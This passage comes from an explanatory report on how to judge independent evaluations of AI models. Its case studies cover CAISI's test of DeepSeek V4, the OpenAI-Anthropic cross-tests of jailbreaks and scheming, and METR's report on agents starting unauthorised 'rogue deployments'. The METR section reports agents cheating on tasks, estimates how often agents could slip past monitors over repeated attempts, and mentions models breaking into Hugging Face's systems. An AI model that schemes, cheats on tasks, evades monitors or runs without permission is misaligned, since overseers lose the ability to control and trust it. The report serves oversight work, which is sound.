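| UK "skilled person" reviews | The financial firm under review | A review by an outsider whom the firm or the regulator appoints |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers | Research on air pollution, with separate committees to oversee and review it |

The British reviews are closest to the proposal for AI, but only when the regulator appoints the reviewer. The accounting levy leaves companies free to choose their auditors. The drug fees pay for an independent review of the evidence, but the companies usually produce that evidence themselves, so the reviewers depend on the design of the trials. A levy also requires a law, and if a fund's income grows with the industry, the people who run it have some reason to want the industry to grow.

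The new state laws mostly do not have someone other than the developer assign the evaluator. California will certify independent evaluators but won't require developers to use them. Connecticut's pilot comes closer, since the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any field, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

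Esposito and Zhang argue that governments should fund tests of advanced AI as they fund measurement standards, through institutes that the law protects from developers' influence. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and its US counterpart has far less. But governments have their own interests, because they buy AI systems and want their own country's companies to succeed. A new administration can also cut an institute's budget or change its priorities, and salary caps make it hard to hire people whom AI companies want.

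Short grants have a different weakness, whether the money is public or private. Adan and colleagues found that such grants can pay for a good individual evaluation but don't sustain a permanent team with its own computers. When the developer releases a new version a year later, the people who knew how to test the old one may have left.

Philanthropy funds some evaluators, which frees them from relying on developers' fees, but a few donors supply much of the money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned essay, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, leaving it to live on its savings. The essay also estimates that one funder, Coefficient Giving, provides 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research, but this figure is only rough because the essay's totals are inconsistent.

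Donors can also have a stake in the companies being evaluated. The essay reports that the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times. There is therefore no clear sign of favouritism, but readers should still know about the investment.

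Donors also have views. Leicht points out that many evaluators share funders with groups that campaign for laws requiring evaluations, so those groups are in effect campaigning for more work for the evaluators. Leicht would prefer for-profit evaluators with no political mission, hired by governments or civil society groups. That would separate the testing from the campaigning, but the evaluators would again have a reason to please their customers. The people proposing new funds also have a stake in the matter. Tlaie worked at SaferAI when the proposal for a pooled fund came out, and Kalkar and several co-authors belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation.

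The hospital could ask the pharmacy company to deposit the fee in advance with a professional body, without waiting for a national fund. The body would pick the testing firm and pay it on delivery, whatever the result. It could set aside part of the fee to pay a second firm to re-mark a random 100 of the 500 answers, the same share as the back-checks in Gujarat. If the first firm had wrongly passed 30 answers, the sample would contain six of them on average, and there would be about a one in a thousand chance that it contained none.

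## Grading real evaluations part by part

Anyone can grade a published evaluation from public documents, usually with one or two questions to the people who ran it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the decision that the evaluation will inform and the result that would change it.
2. Fill in the control table from public documents, such as the developer's technical report, the evaluator's methods and any funding disclosures. Beside each outsider, note whether it would gain from a high or a low result.
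3. Mark anything the documents leave out as undisclosed.
4. Find the part most likely to change the decision, by comparing how far each part could move the result with how far the result is from the threshold.
5. Ask for the cheapest check that would settle that part.

The third step raises the problem of what to assume about an undisclosed part. Buck Shlegeris describes this as a dilemma for people who rate developers. If they assume the worst, developers have a reason to disclose more, but the ratings may be wrong and easy to dismiss. The rating project AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the project less credible. If raters make their best guess instead, a developer with something to hide gets a better rating by staying silent. Someone with a decision to make can often avoid the dilemma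 by checking whether they would decide the same way under a favourable assumption and an unfavourable one. If they would, the missing information doesn't matter to the decision.

In the pharmacy example, suppose the hospital requires a score of 75% and the company reports 80%. The testing firm's choices about ambiguous questions could change the score by about 3 points, which is too little to bring it below 75%. The company's selection of 500 tidy questions from 6,000 could easily have raised the score by more than 5 points. The easiest check is for the pharmacy chain to draw 100 of the original questions at random and for the hospital's pharmacists to mark the model's answers.

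Some checks take much more effort than others. Emailing to ask how many runs the developer made takes almost no effort, and getting a file with the result for each question takes little more. Re-marking a sample takes a few days of expert time. A full rerun or a new test should come last.

### A US government test of a Chinese model

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models.

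Suppose a software company runs its coding agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It would switch to V4 to save money if V4 solved at most 5 percentage points fewer tasks. CAISI's scores included:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
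| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private, abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience, science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Three mathematics tests, average | 98% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is barely acceptable to the company, and by 16 points on PortBench, which is too much. Across the whole evaluation, V4 trails by 14 to 17 points on the hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tests, none of which DeepSeek featured in its own technical report. V4 averages slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on the other six benchmarks.

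CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, so Opus 4.6's odds are about three times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time. The scores average five subject areas with equal weight, so abstract reasoning, with one benchmark in CAISI's list, counts as much as mathematics, with three. A company that only writes software therefore needs a different average.

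| Part | Who controlled it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Outsider | CAISI chose to measure the lag behind US models |
| Data | Outsiders | CAISI, universities, the ARC Prize Foundation and OpenAI, a rival of DeepSeek |
| Secrecy of the test | Outsiders for two tests | PortBench is private and ARC-AGI-2 partly so. The rest are public |
| Tasks | Outsiders | CAISI wrote PortBench and built the hacking test from existing puzzles |
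| Scoring rules | Outsider | CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench |
| Model version | Both | DeepSeek released the weights and CAISI chose which model to run |
| Run | Both | CAISI used its own cloud servers, agent software and budgets, with DeepSeek's recommended model settings |
| Analysis | Outsider | CAISI weighted and combined the results |
| Publication | Outsider | CAISI published. Any review elsewhere in government is undisclosed |
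| Payment | Outsider | CAISI is a government body |

DeepSeek controlled very little of this evaluation, but CAISI, the outside evaluator, also had an interest in the result, which the table doesn't show. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its parent agency, NIST, lists ensuring US dominance of international standards among the centre's tasks. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST.

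CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and didn't choose any based on results. That rules out dropping a test because V4 did well on it, but CAISI could still have chosen skills at which US models were already known to be strong. A dated public list would make the commitment easier to check, especially since the set changes. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, has no ARC-AGI-2 scores and adds a new hacking benchmark.

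Other estimates of the lag are similar to CAISI's eight months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months, in a passage that Willison quotes. CAISI instead compared its estimate with a lag of about two months, which it inferred from DeepSeek's benchmark scores. That comparison makes the disagreement look larger than DeepSeek's stated estimate does.

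CAISI's finding that the US lead is growing is more doubtful. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. The trend could matter to a legislator, but not to a company choosing between two existing models.

DeepSeek has more reason to worry about how CAISI ran the tests. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, where both got about 90%. But a match on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how well CAISI's agent software suits V4. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6%, according to SemiAnalysis, and CAISI got 74%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. If so, the US models' scores are also too low, though perhaps not by the same amount. In the GLM-5.2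 assessment, a prompt recommended by that model's developer raised scores on the mathematics tests by 5% to 10%.

The choice of tasks is therefore the part most likely to change the company's decision, followed by the agent software. The company can check both by running V4 and Opus 4.6 in its own agent software on about 90 tasks that its engineers recently completed. It doesn't need anyone's permission, because V4 is free to download. If the models' results differ on 30% of the tasks, a paired comparison of that size would detect a 16-point gap about 80% of the time. Detecting a gap close to the company's 5-point limit would take many more tasks.

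The company also needs its own cost figures. CAISI compared V4's cost only with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the one US model that met its criteria for performance and price. V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and the differences ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Those figures use DeepSeek's published prices and count only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failed attempts.

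CAISI's V4 evaluation measured only capability and cost, so a decision that also depends on how safely a model behaves would need other evidence. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment also tested safeguards, and found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit. A House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) on Chinese open-weight models warns that they may behave differently from other models in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

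In that assessment, CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off to measure what they could do, and with them on to measure what they would refuse. Both choices are reasonable, but customers get only the version with safeguards, which may do worse on hacking tasks than the capability scores suggest.

Adding a second government can reduce the influence of one state's interests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test the hacking skills of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Its weights were not yet public, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited the evaluators to a selection of tests. The UK and US are close allies, so a co-evaluator from a country with no leading AI company would be more convincing.

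### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, then published the results at the same time. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run.

Suppose a company was choosing between Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 for a public chatbot. The chatbot had to keep its hidden instructions secret and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI's main findings were:

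| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% |
| Keeping a phrase secret, a harder test | Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini |
| Following the system's instructions over a user's | Claude models slightly beat o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without tools | Claude models refused up to 70%. o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements |
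| Scheming, such as deceiving the user | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 also behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

The control table for OpenAI's half, with Anthropic as the developer, is:

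| Part | Who controlled it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Outsider | OpenAI |
| Data | Outsider | OpenAI |
| Secrecy of the test | Outsider | Anthropic had not built its models around these tests, but OpenAI used some of them routinely on its own |
| Tasks | Outsider | OpenAI, with some prompts found by attacking its own models |
| Scoring rules | Outsider | OpenAI, with automatic graders |
| Model version | Both | Released Claude models, with some outer safeguards relaxed |
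| Run | Both | OpenAI ran the tests through Anthropic's public service |
| Analysis | Outsider | OpenAI |
| Publication | Outsider | OpenAI published. Its description of the method mentions no right of review for Anthropic |
| Payment | Undisclosed | Probably each company paid for its own staff |

On paper, this evaluation is almost as independent of the developer as CAISI's, but a direct competitor controlled most of it. A competitor has a reason to make the developer's model look bad. This one also had a reason to be fair or even gentle, because the developer was about to publish results on the competitor's models. The results don't show which incentive was stronger.

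OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions may have favoured Anthropic. People had searched for prompts that defeated particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then gave the same prompts to Claude, which may have other weaknesses that nobody had searched for. OpenAI acknowledges this and says Claude's lead on the test was to be expected. A test built from a model's known failures can put that model at a disadvantage, although the usual worry about a developer's own test is that it flatters the developer's models.

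Scoring is the part most likely to change which chatbot the company chooses. The password test doesn't distinguish the models because all three got full marks. On jailbreaks o3 was ahead, but OpenAI found that in one scenario Claude did about as well as o3 once it accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. The easiest check is to have two people grade 100 randomly chosen jailbreak answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. If the automatic grader was wrong much more often about one model, the company should discount the ranking.

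A company should also check which reasoning setting an evaluation used and look only at results for the setting it plans to use. Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning on than with it off, and Claude models showed the same pattern in one jailbreak scenario.

On the factual questions, the choice of scoring rule can decide which model wins. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. The first wins if the rule rewards making fewer false statements, and the second wins if it rewards giving more correct answers. A hospital would probably prefer the first model, and a quiz website the second.

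OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's. By the time OpenAI published the results in late August, it had also launched GPT-5, so customers reading about o3 were reading about an older model. The exercise did broaden the tests, however. OpenAI credited Anthropic with scenarios on subjects such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" that were outside OpenAI's usual priorities.

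### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after studying Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It tested internal models and used private information from the companies, as well as system cards and other public research.

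METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal case. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for one that would be very hard to stop. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an online summary, reports that METR analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour, that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and that monitoring caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios.

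What staff do after an alarm matters as much as the monitor's catch rate. If one alarm is enough for staff to shut an agent down, the agent has at most a 20% chance of getting its first attempt past the monitor. If staff ignore alarms and the agent gets five independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor could be as high as 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Suppose a regulator read the report in May 2026 to decide whether to set emergency limits on companies' internal use of agents. It would set the limits if agents could start a deployment that staff couldn't stop.

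| Part | Who controlled it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Outsider | METR chose the question, but companies chose whether to take part |
| Data | Both | METR's own tests and public sources, plus information from the companies |
| Secrecy of the test | Unclear | Internal models may run where the developer can see the questions |
| Tasks | Both | METR ran its own tests and also used results from system cards |
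| Scoring rules | Outsider | METR judged means, motive and opportunity |
| Model version | Developers | Each company supplied the internal models it considered its most capable |
| Run | Both | METR tested models that the companies made available |
| Analysis | Outsider | METR |
| Publication | Both | METR needed no approval for the report, but companies decided which private facts it could include |
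| Payment | Outsider | METR takes no fee for risk assessments but accepts free use of models |

METR is unusually open about the weaknesses of this arrangement. Any company could withdraw without public notice up to the point when it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed removals only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It says its need for good relationships with companies influenced these choices.

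These pressures all tend to make the report milder, which makes the worrying half of its conclusion more credible. The reassuring half, that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment very robust, needs more checking. It depends partly on what the companies told METR about their security and monitoring, and a company with worse safeguards could have withdrawn from the evaluation.

Publication is therefore the most important row for the regulator. METR wrote a private report for each participant before it wrote the public one, so the easiest check is to ask the four companies for those reports. The regulator can also ask other leading developers whether they joined and then left, and neither request requires new testing.

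The report's date also limits what it can support. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. In July and August, METR was already investigating how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A regulator reading the report in December 2026 shouldn't rely on its reassuring findings.

### What the rules require

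Three sets of rules call for outside evaluation or auditing of leading developers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to companies that sign it, Illinois's SB 315 is a state law, and the White House Accord is a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant wording of the first two. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed under the Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

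| Rule | What it requires | Words about independence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Outsiders conduct model evaluations | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" |
| Illinois SB 315, section 10(d) | A yearly audit of whether the developer complies with the section | "a third party" performs "an independent audit" |
| White House Accord | Six companies hire auditors | Auditors must be from outside the company |

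These words mean only that the evaluator belongs to another organisation, which was also true of the testing firm in the pharmacy example. They don't specify who chooses the tasks and scoring rules, whether the developer can edit or delay the report, or how much other business the developer may do with the evaluator.

The EU Code covers the run most directly, because outsiders must conduct the evaluations. It also calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels:

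- At the first level, evaluators can send questions to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works.
- At the second, they also get limited access to the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible words, and substantial information.
- At the third, they get full access, including the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information.

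According to the paper, all three can count as "appropriate", depending on which of the Code's standards applies. The time evaluators get varies just as much. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while some other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. Someone who reads that a developer met the Code's standard should therefore ask what access the evaluators had and for how long.

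Illinois's audit checks whether a developer complies with the law, which requires it, among other things, to publish a safety framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could describe a weak approach, follow it exactly and pass that part of the audit. The audit could still reveal that a developer had broken its own promises, but the auditor wouldn't necessarily repeat any safety tests. The developer also hires the auditor.

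According to Reuters, minimum standards for companies' internal controls under the Accord are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Companies may therefore sign contracts before anyone knows what the auditors will have to check. An auditor could protect itself with a clause that lets it renegotiate the scope and budget once the standards appear.

A regulator that wants more independent evaluations could fill these gaps without rewriting the rules by asking for a completed control table with every audit or evaluation, along with the contract terms on payment and publication. A developer could still keep control of a part, but the regulator would know which parts to check.

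### Where to look first

A hospital buying a tool should start with the data, the labels and the exclusions. The best check is a silent trial on its own cases, as with the sepsis models. For the pharmacy model, with a threshold of 75%, 100 ward questions are a reasonable start. A score of 60% would rule the model out, since its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If the model scored 71%, the hospital would need a larger trial, because the interval of about 62% to 80% includes the threshold. Once the hospital has its own results, it matters much less who paid for the company's original test.

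For a company choosing a model, the tasks and run settings matter most. Public rankings can narrow the list to two or three models, which the company can then compare on its own recent work with its own software. It should record each model's exact version and host, and repeat the comparison when either changes. If it can't afford its own test, it should give the most weight to private tests that resemble its work, and check whether the test's owner competes with any of the developers.

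Regulators need to look first at the model version, the evaluator's access and the publication rights. They should ask whether the evaluators tested the most capable model in use, counting internal models, and whether the developer has changed it since. They should also ask for the unredacted reports and for every evaluation the developer commissioned, including unfinished and unpublished ones. If a safety claim rests on a model's failure to do something dangerous, a second team should try to get the model to do it with different methods. Regulators may also be able to compel answers that a hospital or a company could only request, so if a row in the table is undisclosed, they should formally ask about it before accepting the claim.
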